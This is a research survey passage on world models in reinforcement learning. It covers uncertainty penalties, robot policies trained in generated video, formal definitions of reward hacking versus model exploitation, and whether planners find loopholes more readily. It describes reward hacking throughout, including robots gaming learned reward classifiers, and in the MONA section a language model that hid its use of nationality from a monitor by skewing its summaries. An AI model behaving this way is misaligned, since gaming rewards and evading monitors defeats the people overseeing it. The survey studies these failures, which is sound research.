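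Janner and colleagues first derived this bound by assuming that the model's error would grow quickly as the policy changed. Under that assumption, the best choice was not to use the model at all. They then measured the error and found that it grew more slowly for models trained on more data, which justified short rollouts. MBPO learned from less data than earlier model-based methods, and its final performance was about as good as that of the best model-free methods. It also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed completely.

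Short rollouts need a lot of computation. According to *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020), MBPO makes 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC, the model-free algorithm it builds on, and must also generate many rollouts. Short rollouts also rely on the value function for everything after step k, and Chang and colleagues found that it can have serious errors of its own. A fixed k is a compromise between regions where the model is accurate and regions where it isn't, so *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts the length of each rollout to the model's uncertainty.

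An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings cannot collect new data to correct its model. For this setting, *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward r wherever the model is uncertain:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the model's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets how much it counts. If u is a valid upper estimate of the model's error, the learned policy's real return is at least

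η(π) − 2λε_u(π)

for every alternative policy π, where ε_u(π) is the uncertainty that π is expected to encounter. The learned policy can therefore compete with any policy that stays where the model is reliable. MOReL, a related method from the same year, builds a pessimistic version of the environment that discourages the policy from leaving known regions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

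The guarantee depends on u, but the model's true error is unknown. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains that, in practice, each network in MOPO's ensemble predicts a standard deviation along with the next state, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. The penalty is therefore small in regions where every network predicts the wrong next state with a small standard deviation.

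Pessimism can also rule out good behaviour. Suppose a cleaning robot's usual routine has a predicted return of 6 and a total uncertainty of 0.5, while a new routine has a predicted return of 9 and an uncertainty of 2. For any λ above 2, the robot keeps to its usual routine, even if the prediction of 9 is correct. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the recordings include an expert. MOPO is still in use, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapted it to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

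### Robot policies trained on generated video

Many current robots run on *vision-language-action* policies, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually learn by imitating human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but training on physical robots is slow and expensive, so several groups now train the policies in a world model that generates video.

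Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, give an example in which their world model generated video of a successful grasp, but the grasp failed when the robot carried out the same task. They call such mismatches *hallucinations*, and warn that a policy rewarded for them will learn to exploit the model's errors instead of getting better at the task. The reward in their system comes from a separate network that predicts from the generated images whether the task is complete, so errors in that network can also produce false successes.

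WoVR has three remedies:

- **A steadier simulator.** The world model always sees the first real image of the episode alongside its latest predictions, which keeps the scene from drifting. It also trains on slightly noisy images, so that it copes better with its own imperfect output.
- **Starting near the difficult part.** Some rollouts begin from recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail. The model no longer has to imagine everything that leads up to them.
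- **Updating the simulator.** After a first round of training, the improved policy collects new real data, and the researchers use them to refine the world model.

The tests of WoVR used LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and started from a policy trained on one demonstration of each task. For each group of ten tasks, every method could use 2,500 trajectories from the actual benchmark environment. GRPO, the model-free method, used them to train the policy directly. It runs the policy several times from the same starting point and reinforces the attempts that score above the average of those runs. WMPO, an earlier world-model method, used them to train its simulator. The table gives success rates in percent.

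| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| GRPO (model-free) | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Both world-model methods had higher average success rates on the actual tasks than the model-free one. Imagined successes cannot inflate these rates, so any exploitation did not cancel out the benefit of the extra practice. The exception is WMPO on the long tasks, where it did not improve on the starting policy, as one would expect if errors compound.

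This comparison holds the amount of real data equal, but little else. The world-model methods also trained on a great deal of simulated experience, and WoVR's simulator started from a 5-billion-parameter video model already trained on other footage. GRPO normally needs far more than 2,500 trajectories, so a larger budget might narrow the gap. The gap was smaller with a stronger starting policy, which succeeded 88.1 percent of the time. GRPO raised that to 89.7 percent, WMPO to 92.4 and WoVR to 96.0.

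Direct comparisons like this are rare. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) surveyed 160 benchmarks and found only 11 that explicitly compare world-model policies with policies that act directly.

WoVR's training curves show that, during the first round, success in the world model kept rising while success in the real environment lagged behind. Refining the model with data from the improved policy narrowed the gap. The source of the data mattered more than the quantity. On the Spatial and Object tasks, adding 1,000 trajectories from the original policy raised average success from 75.8 to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy raised it to 82.5 percent. Starting some rollouts near the difficult part of a task added 2.8 points.

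The gains carried over to physical robots. On three tasks with a Franka arm, the starting policy succeeded in 51.1 percent of trials, WMPO in 64.5 percent and WoVR in 80.0 percent. On a less precise arm, the AgileX Piper, the success rates were 15.5, 18.9 and 28.9 percent. Each method had 30 trials per task, and the experiments did not include model-free training for comparison.

### Discounting doubtful successes

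Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, tested a newer kind of uncertainty penalty. They trained a network to estimate how badly the world model is hallucinating in each eight-frame clip, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used this score H to shrink the reward R:

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

On three groups of LIBERO tasks, HaWMPO averaged a 63.7 percent success rate, against 60.9 for WoVR, 56.8 for WMPO and 48.7 for the starting policy. To compare the methods fairly, Chen and colleagues trained each world model only once, so WoVR was run without its simulator updates.

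The average combines mixed results. With α = 0.3, the discount raised success on Spatial tasks from 69.2 to 77.2 percent and on Object tasks from 49.6 to 52.2 percent, but lowered it on Goal tasks from 64.0 to 61.6 percent. With α = 1, success on Goal tasks rose to 66.2 percent. An engineer therefore has to tune α for the task, much as with MOPO's λ.

The formula also limits the discount's effect. With α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success keeps 70 percent of its reward, so it still earns more than a failure. GRPO, which HaWMPO uses for training, rescales rewards within each group of attempts, so the discount cancels out if failures earn nothing and all the successes in a group are equally doubtful.

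Chen and colleagues' detector agreed well with human judgements, with an AUROC of 0.94 on 50 clips. The warning scores that Tian and colleagues tried did far worse, but they were tested on plans already optimised against the model. Chen and colleagues' clips came from trajectories with recorded real outcomes, so the result does not show how well the detector works once a policy has trained against its scores.

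On a physical G1 robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, WoVR in 29 and the starting policy in 27, differences that could easily be due to chance.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends short rollouts to tasks with several stages. The policy practises each stage separately, starting from a recorded state at the beginning of that stage, and each stage has its own reward and time limit. On a real robot, the success rate for a four-stage phone-packaging task rose from 30 to 75 percent. Someone has to divide the task into stages and supply a reward for each, so the specification can be wrong in more places.

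WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Zhou and colleagues apply noise that stays consistent over a whole block of actions, so the policy can try new movements that are still smooth. Adding separate random noise to each action makes the arm jitter, and the world model predicts jittery movements poorly. Across six real-robot tasks, WoVR+ raised average success by 16.7 percent over the policy trained on demonstrations.

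### Comparing simulators with real robots

Generated video can look convincing and still show the wrong outcome. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in seven world models by giving them the actions from recordings of robots and human hands at work. The recordings last about two minutes, and roughly 40 percent of the attempts in them fail. An AI model checks each predicted outcome against a list of facts from the real one, such as whether the gripper is holding the cup.

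GE-Sim 2.0, the best model on the main robot, scored 73 out of 100 for correct outcomes in the first 30 seconds and 60 over full episodes. The other four models tested on that robot scored 51 to 56 in the first 30 seconds and 33 to 42 over full episodes. GE-Sim 2.0 was much better at predicting the robot's own movements than at predicting outcomes, scoring 97 over full episodes for keeping the arm in the right place across three camera views. A model can therefore track the arm accurately and still be wrong about whether it picked anything up.

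These scores count a success predicted as a failure the same as a failure predicted as a success, although training inside the model would reinforce only the second kind of error. The actions also came from people and from a policy running on the real robot, and nobody chose them to score well in the world models. A policy trained inside one of these models would probably encounter failures predicted as successes more often than the benchmark suggests.

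Better data might prevent some of this. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, propose that hallucinations concentrate where training data are sparse, and that simple measures of data coverage can detect them and guide further data collection. They built a 427-hour dataset covering 210 tasks to test the idea. Their proposal fits WoVR's result that 1,000 trajectories from the improved policy helped more than 1,000 from the old one.

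### When real reward is close to zero

*When the World Model Lies*, a March 2026 preprint by Khassanov, reports a much larger gap between imagined and real reward. The agent was DreamerV3, a predecessor of Dreamer 4, and the task was AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives almost no reward along the way. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, which was 50 times the average reward of 0.030 in the agent's recorded experience.

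A ratio like this is not very informative when the real reward is close to zero. If the agent had earned 0.003 instead of 0.030, the ratio would have been 500, with almost no change in what it imagined or achieved. If it had earned nothing, the ratio would be undefined. In Khassanov's figures, imagined reward after 100,000 steps was 0.10 and real reward was 0.002, which is also a ratio of 50. The difference between the two then grew fifteenfold, from 0.098 to 1.47, and this difference is the better measure of how far the agent's predictions had moved from reality.

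Recorded experience includes attempts by earlier versions of the policy, so some gap would appear even if the agent were really improving. But the agent's return when tested in the maze stayed below 0.05, so real improvement probably doesn't explain the gap. In a version of the maze with frequent rewards, the gap stayed below 0.05. This suggests that the reward predictor went wrong because it had too few rewards to learn from.

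Khassanov also proposes an early warning of the reward gap. About 50,000 steps before the gap opened, the world model's predictions of the next state grew closer to the estimates it made after seeing the actual observation. The correlation was −0.91, but two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The proposed remedies include a penalty like MOPO's, based on disagreement among five reward predictors. Khassanov expects the remedies together to shrink the gap about 14-fold, but that figure was predicted by a model, not measured.

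The policy pursued imagined reward produced by the agent's own reward predictor, and it gained almost nothing in the real maze, in reward or in progress towards the goal. The environment's reward was therefore not at fault in this case.

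## How exploiting a model differs from exploiting a reward

Unlike the robot in that maze, the boat in CoastRunners collected the reward it pursued. But the two failures look almost the same mathematically. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, contains the first formal definition of reward hacking, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026) adapted to world models in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*.

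### Two kinds of reversal

Both definitions compare policies by their value, J, which is the total discounted reward a policy earns on average. Skalse and colleagues take a true reward and a proxy reward in the same environment. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Here, an agent that switches from π to π′ earns more proxy reward but does worse at the real task.

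For model exploitation, the reward stays the same and the *transition model* varies. This is the part of a world model that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The real environment and the learned model are *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π) < J_model(π′)

An agent that relies on the model will prefer π′, although π would earn more in reality.

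These definitions depend only on how the model ranks policies. A model that overestimates the value of every policy by the same amount is inaccurate, but it gives the agent nothing to exploit because the ranking is unchanged. Even tiny errors, however, can reverse the ranking of two policies with nearly equal value.

Small details can determine whether a proxy is hackable. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has a true reward of 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy gives 1 for each room. The proxy never ranks two choices of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward, because any two rooms are worth more than any single one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom more than cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the attic and bedroom are together worth only 2.5.

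### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

Bhamidipaty and colleagues' main theorem shows that any two transition models form an exploitable pair unless either model is *trivial* or the two are *equivalent*. A trivial model gives all policies the same value, and equivalent models rank all policies identically. The result holds if the set of policies contains an *open subset*, which means that at least some policies stay in the set when any of their action probabilities shift slightly in either direction.

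The proof uses a simple geometric idea. Suppose a cleaning robot can adjust the probability that it vacuums when it sees dust and the probability that it mops when it sees a spill. Near its current policy, raising the vacuuming probability by 0.01 adds 2 to the real value, and raising the mopping probability by 0.01 adds 1. The learned model swaps these two numbers. If the robot raises its mopping probability by 0.01 and lowers its vacuuming probability by 0.01, its predicted value rises by 1 and its real value falls by 1, so the old and new policies are a reversed pair.

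The *gradient* of a value is an arrow that points towards the steepest increase. In this example, the real arrow is (2, 1) and the model's is (1, 2). Whenever the two arrows point in different directions, some small step increases one value and decreases the other. To rule out a reversal, the model's arrow must point the same way as the real one at every policy in the open subset.

That condition is very demanding. With finitely many states and actions, a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the arrows agree throughout a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically. They would then be equivalent, and the theorem excludes equivalent models.

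The theorem applies even if the agent considers only policies whose value is close to the best achievable, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for rewards, which the new theorem includes as a special case. Their proof relied on value being linear in the reward, so that doubling every reward doubles every policy's value. Value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because an error at one step changes where the agent is at every later step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore needed a different argument, which works for both rewards and transitions.

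### Where the parallel breaks down

Any case of model exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking. When a flawed model ranks a worse policy above a better one, we can define a new reward from how the two policies behave in the real environment. The reward for taking an action in a state is how often the worse policy does so minus how often the better policy does, with later steps counting for less. In the real environment, this reward favours the worse policy, just as the flawed model did.

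Suppose a robot sweeps a table fast because its model wrongly predicts that fast sweeping clears the table better than careful sweeping. A robot with a perfect model would make the same choice if its reward was positive for fast sweeps and negative for careful ones. Someone who saw only the robot's choice could not tell whether the model or the reward was at fault.

Conversely, an error in the reward cannot always be reproduced as an error in the transition model. Suppose the true reward gives a robot a point for each flash of its light, and the proxy gives a point for each beep. A robot that always flashes scores higher than one that always beeps under the true reward, but lower under the proxy. No error in the transition model could cause this reversal, because the reward depends only on what the robot does and not on what happens next.

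Another difference appears when the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward and almost any such set, some imperfect but informative proxy is unhackable. They gradually change the true reward until it is about to reverse the ranking of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie just before the reversal, and the reward at that tie is a safe proxy.

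Suppose all three rooms matter equally, but the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and bedroom. If the robot must choose one of the eight possible combinations of rooms to clean, this proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. A robot that flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and never cleans the other rooms, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that cleans only the kitchen scores lower on the proxy (0) but higher on the true reward (1).

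Bhamidipaty and colleagues noticed that the original theorem needs an extra condition that excludes some sets of policies, including any set of only two. With two policies, an imperfect proxy either ties them, which makes it uninformative, or reverses their order, which makes it hackable.

They also showed that the guarantee does not carry over to models. In a household version of their counterexample, a robot earns 1 for each step it spends mopping in the kitchen or vacuuming in the living room, and is equally likely to start in either room. It has three policies: do the right job in both rooms, do the wrong job in both, or mop everywhere. Whatever a model predicts about how the robot moves between rooms, the first policy scores highest and the second lowest. Every model therefore ranks the policies in the same order, so no imperfect model can rank them differently without reversing the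 order of any two.

In this counterexample, all models rank the three policies correctly, so a flawed model does no harm. The counterexample removes a guarantee, but it gives no reason to expect that agents with few policies will exploit their models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave open whether some simple condition on the task would restore the guarantee.

### How far ahead a flawed model is safe

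Tiny reversals rarely matter in practice, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a more tolerant version. A model is *ε-exploitable* if there are two policies where the real environment favours one by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this cannot happen if the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

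Here δ is the model's worst error, meaning the largest gap between the real and predicted probability of any event across all states and actions.

With a tolerance of 1, the most reward the agent can earn in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

Some models reach this limit exactly. Imagine a robot that earns a reward of 1 for every step it spends working at the top of a staircase. If it works carefully it never falls, and if it hurries it has a 1 percent chance of falling at each step, after which it earns nothing. Its model swaps the two risks, so the robot hurries. At a horizon of 11 steps, working carefully is worth 11 and hurrying is worth 10, so the model's error lowers the robot's expected reward by 1. At a horizon of 101 steps, the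 values are 101 and 50.5, so the same 1 percent error halves the expected reward.

δ is the worst error anywhere, so a single bad prediction can determine it. If a model is perfect except in one situation, where it predicts something that never happens, δ is 1 and the safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 is two steps. Most learned models probably have such a situation. Calculating δ also requires knowing the real environment, so the formula is more useful for understanding how errors build up than for certifying a robot.

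The size of a model's error is also a poor predictor of the damage. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared several models of a three-state environment at an effective horizon of 10. One model had an error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66, while another had a smaller error of 0.64 but a largest reversal of 4.35. The formula could rule out only reversals above 8.79 for the first model and above 8.52 for the second.

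### From possible reversals to actual failures

These theorems apply to environments with finitely many states and actions, where the agent always knows the current state. They show only that a reversed pair of policies exists, and whether an agent finds it depends on how the agent searches. DINO-WM is surely imperfect, yet the cross-entropy method lost no working plans with it on PushT or PointMaze.

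Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if some policy has a low proxy score and a high true value, even if no agent would find that policy. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The proxy would enormously undervalue this policy, but the robot would not find it.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what people usually mean by the term. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the situations and actions produced by a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two correlate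 when people drive normally. When an agent optimised for speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the base policy. The same pattern appeared in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model from human feedback.

A similar standard would work for world models. In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, the policies trained in the two least random simulations did slightly worse in the real game than the random play used to train the simulator.

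### Which fault more data will fix

An agent that exploits its model usually receives less reward than it predicted, and it can learn from that error. A reward hacker with an accurate model receives exactly the reward it predicted, so nothing in its experience shows that the outcome was a mistake, and more experience of the same kind will not correct its behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly distinguish reward hacking, where the reward itself is wrong, from learning from fixed recordings, where the agent struggles because the recordings cover too little of the environment.

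*AI Finds A Way* describes a home robot that is supposed to minimise visible clutter and might do so by hiding things in the wrong cabinets or under tables. The table covers the possible combinations of faults for a similar robot that tidies toys. The right reward increases with each toy in the toy box, and the wrong reward increases with each toy that is out of sight.

| Model | Reward | What the robot does | Reward received | Effect of more real data |
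|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Carries the toys to the box | As predicted | No correction needed |
| Wrong | Right | Throws toys at the box from across the room and misses | Less than predicted | Corrects the model |
| Right | Wrong | Pushes the toys under the sofa | As predicted | Leaves the reward wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Throws toys behind the sofa, but they bounce back into view | Less than predicted | Corrects the model, so the robot hides toys better |

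When the model and the reward are both wrong, the two faults can cancel out. Suppose the robot's model wrongly predicts that toys under the sofa will stay visible. The robot then puts the toys in the box, as its owner wanted. More data would correct the model, and the robot would start putting the toys under the sofa.

Even when only the model is wrong, the agent has to act in the real environment to discover the mistake. The Doom agent never did so during training, so nothing corrected its tricks. An agent that does act there is likely to try a plan its model overrates and discover the error, but it may never try a good plan the model underrates.

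Exploiting an error in a learned reward can count as exploiting a model or exploiting a reward, depending on how the agent uses the learned reward. In the ant maze, the learned reward only predicted the reward the environment would give. In other systems, the learned reward is the only reward. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list that accompanies Krakovna and colleagues' article, includes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its reward came from a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. The robot found a peculiar way of moving its arm that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker.

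More attempts would only have confirmed that the trick worked. The classifier needed new information from people, and Krakovna and colleagues note that extra feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit a learned reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that optimises the repaired reward does at least as well on the true reward as the reference policy, which rules out hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

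To find out which fault a robot has, an engineer could therefore compare the reward it predicted, the reward it received, and a person's judgement of the result. A gap between the predicted and received rewards points to the model, while a gap between the received reward and the person's judgement points to the reward.

### Rewards for states that cannot occur

A flawed model can also predict states that would never occur in the real environment, and it is unclear what the correct reward for such states would be. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) studied this problem in Shooter, a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 20 for a bullseye or 10 for any other hit. The shape of the explosion shows whether the hit was a bullseye.

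In one version of the experiment, the world model predicts each pixel from a small patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to contain everything that determines the explosion's shape, so the model predicts a malformed explosion that never appears in the game. A reward function written by someone who knows the rules would reward only the real explosions, so it would give this image 0. The planner would then predict a penalty for shooting and no reward to offset it.

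The reward function is correct for every screen that the game can produce, and it would still be correct for all of them if it gave the malformed explosion 20 points, or 1,000. Real data cannot determine how many points the malformed explosion should get, because that image never occurs in it.

Talvitie solves this by running the model and the game side by side with the same actions and pairing each imagined image with the reward the game gave at that step. The reward predictor learns that this particular malformed explosion is worth 20. The predictor is then specialised to one flawed model, so a model with different flaws would need its own.

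Talvitie compared this approach with using the hand-written reward and with using a reward learned only from real screens. With the small patch, planners using the hand-written reward failed under both methods Talvitie tried for training the world model. Planners using the reward learned from real screens did somewhat better. Planners using the reward trained on imagined screens did about as well as planners with a perfect model when the world model was trained with the better of the two methods.

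These failures happened even though each round of training added 500 new rollouts, gathered partly with the agent's current policy. The model could not represent the correct explosion, however many it saw. More data corrects model exploitation only if the model can learn the right prediction.

Shooter is a toy problem, and Talvitie's guarantees assume an environment with no randomness. But systems such as WoVR face a similar difficulty when a separate network judges whether generated video shows a successful grasp. If the video shows a cup half merged with the gripper, there is no real example to check the judgement against.

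### Should "specification gaming" include model exploitation?

Researchers use the term both ways. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes the Doom agent that put out simulated fireballs and planners that choose plans through the worst-modelled parts of an environment. Krakovna and colleagues' article justifies this broad usage by counting the training environment as part of the task specification, which makes exploiting a simulator bug specification gaming. One of their examples is a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A policy trained in a learned simulator can exploit the simulator's errors in much the same way.

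It can also be hard to separate a reward from its environment. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the boat in CoastRunners would probably not have learned to go in circles on a track with no lagoon or with the targets laid out differently. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the 2018 post that introduced the list, calls the category "somewhat vague".

Specification gaming is usually defined as satisfying the literal objective, which supports a narrower use of the term. A planner that ends up on the wrong side of a wall has not satisfied any objective. Krakovna and colleagues also say that misspecification causes these behaviours, "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", and a learned world model is part of that algorithm. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise reserves the term for cases where the designers' specification is flawed. It uses "goal misgeneralization"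 for cases where a system learns to pursue the wrong goal despite a correct specification.

A practical test is whether the agent receives the reward in the environment where its designers meant it to perform. Another entry on the list describes a model-based agent that was rewarded for the forward velocity of Half-cheetah, a simulated runner. The agent made the runner spin until the physics simulator produced an overflow error. The designers had chosen that simulator as the environment, and the agent received the reward there, so this is specification gaming under either usage. The Doom agent's tricks earned no reward in the game it was supposed to play, so under the narrow usage they are only model exploitation.

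The narrow usage is better for comparing agents with and without world models. A model-free agent has no world model to exploit, so the broad usage adds a type of failure that only model-based agents can have. Model-based agents would then look more prone to specification gaming partly by definition, even if they were no more likely to find a loophole in a reward that both kinds of agent shared.

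## Whether foresight finds loopholes that trial and error misses

When two agents share a flawed reward, the main reason to expect more gaming from the one with a world model is that it can work out a loophole before trying it. The argument has four premises:

1. A model-free learner reinforces only behaviour that it has tried.
2. A planner can score sequences of actions that nobody has tried.
3. The planner's world model predicts every step of the loophole correctly.
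4. The planner's reward predictor gives the result a high score.

If all of these are true, a planner can carry out a new hack on its first attempt, while a model-free agent has to find the hack by chance before it can learn it.

Suppose a cleaning robot's reward comes from a wall camera that detects mess. Fetching a cloth, carrying it across the room and hanging it over the lens takes eight particular actions in a row, and the robot has four options at each step. A robot acting at random therefore has a 1 in 65,536 (4⁸) chance of covering the lens on each attempt. At one attempt a minute, it would need about 45 days on average.

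A planner needs only a correct one-step model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can chain eight predictions to find where any eight-action sequence leads, without moving the robot. Checking all 65,536 sequences takes 87,380 predictions, because sequences that start the same way share their early steps.

Real planners rarely check every sequence. One that samples 300 at random would find the right sequence about 0.5 percent of the time, and one that samples 9,000 would find it about 13 percent of the time. The cross-entropy method improves on random sampling when some candidates score better than others. But if the reward rises only once the cloth covers the lens, a candidate with only the first seven actions right scores no better than one with none right. A planner therefore relies on trial and error too, although its trials use far fewer resources.

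The model also has to be accurate. If it predicts each step correctly 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all eight steps correctly 92 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step, that falls to 43 percent. Improving a world model therefore reduces model exploitation but makes it easier for a planner to find real loopholes. Uncertainty penalties such as MOPO's would not stop the planner from using these loopholes, because the model predicts every step correctly and with low uncertainty.

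### Combining steps from separate attempts

The premise that a model-free learner reinforces only what it has tried is true of single steps, but not always of whole sequences. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching tool that displays the update after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

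Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and α controls how far each update moves the estimate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and its value can come from a different attempt.

Suppose someone hands the robot a cloth beside the camera on Monday, and the robot happens to cover the lens with it. On Tuesday the robot picks up a cloth elsewhere, carries it to the same spot and puts it down. Q-learning can pass the high value from Monday back through Tuesday's steps, one step per visit, until the robot prefers to fetch a cloth, carry it to the camera and cover the lens, even though it has never performed that sequence from start to finish.

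Methods that reinforce whole attempts, such as GRPO, can reinforce a hack only after the agent has completed it at least once.

A world model still has an advantage over Q-learning because it learns from everything the agent observes, whether or not a reward follows. A robot might learn while doing laundry that cloths block light. If its designers later install the wall camera, a planner can apply that knowledge to the new reward immediately, while a Q-learning agent has to learn new values.

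### Loopholes in behaviour the agent already shows

Agents already fall into some loopholes by accident, so they don't have to discover them. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a model-free algorithm to train a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that estimates from camera images whether a robot has completed its instructions.

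Training with Robometer's scores as the reward raised the robot's success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 percent. It also raised the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points, from 14.1 percent. When Luo and colleagues used the simulator's own measure of task completion as the reward, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. The larger rise in wrong-drawer failures therefore came from Robometer's scores.

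Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Most failures made little progress with any drawer, so attempts that opened the wrong one scored well above average. The usual check would have revealed little of this problem, because Robometer separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.85. Its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-drawer failures was only 0.54.

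Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each possible attempt τ a probability of

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)e^(r(τ)/β)

where π₀ is the initial policy, r(τ) is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. Wrong-drawer failures easily meet this condition.

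The averages above imply that the remaining failures scored about 0.18. If every attempt earned the average for its type and β were 0.5, the formula would raise successes from 17 to 30 percent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 percent. Both increase because the remaining failures, which scored much lower, become less common.

The formula also shows a limit of trial and error, which is that an attempt with zero probability under the initial policy stays at zero however much reward it would earn. But Luo and colleagues note that actual fine-tuning can create new behaviour.

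Because the formula depends on what the policy already does, it can predict some hacks before training. Luo and colleagues tested this on a task where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target. They compared Robometer's scores for those two outcomes and predicted that training would increase decoy stacking in only one of three arrangements. Decoy stacking rose from 20 to 69 percent in that arrangement and fell from 18 percent to zero in the other two. This kind of check was correct in all nine of their studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training.

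The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3 percent of 120 trials with the initial policy, 24.2 percent after training with Robometer and 10.0 percent after training on task completion.

The repair uses the simulator to return every object the instruction does not mention to its starting position, then scores the altered images with Robometer, so opening the wrong drawer no longer counts as progress. In the stacking arrangement where training had favoured the decoy, the repaired reward eliminated decoy stacking and raised success from 19 to 82 percent.

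A planner could make the check before training less reliable because it can choose action sequences that never appeared in the initial attempts. Luo and colleagues did not test a planner, so their study is evidence that model-free agents amplify familiar mistakes, but not that planners avoid them.

### Reaching a hack by degrees

Model-free agents can also reach new hacks through a series of small improvements. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave model-free agents nine flawed rewards across four environments. They varied the agents' network size, and in some cases their training time, action precision or observation quality. Five of the nine rewards led to lower true reward, and four of those five produced a sudden change in behaviour as the networks grew.

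One of the environments simulated cars joining a motorway, again with average speed as the proxy for short commutes. Smaller networks learned to merge the car they controlled into the traffic. Larger ones stopped it on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute time, because one car was stuck. A policy could presumably learn to stop the car by braking slightly more at each update, without predicting the final result.

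Pan and colleagues' findings support the foresight argument only indirectly. They suggest that stronger agents often game flawed rewards more, whether their strength comes from a world model or something else.

A hack is harder to find by trial and error when its early steps earn nothing by themselves. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call a hack *multi-step* if at least two of its steps are needed for the high return and none of them is enough alone. In one experiment, a language model had to summarise a made-up loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In these data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow did so 70 percent of the time.

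Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to describe the same finances more negatively for some nationalities, then base its decision on the tone of that description. The model started with a version of this hack that needed little coordination between the summary and the decision, and later found a better one that needed more. So trial and error can find a coordinated hack when a cruder version already earns some reward. But this task had only two steps, and the eight-action camera hack offers no partial reward.

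### Bugs that a learned model has never seen

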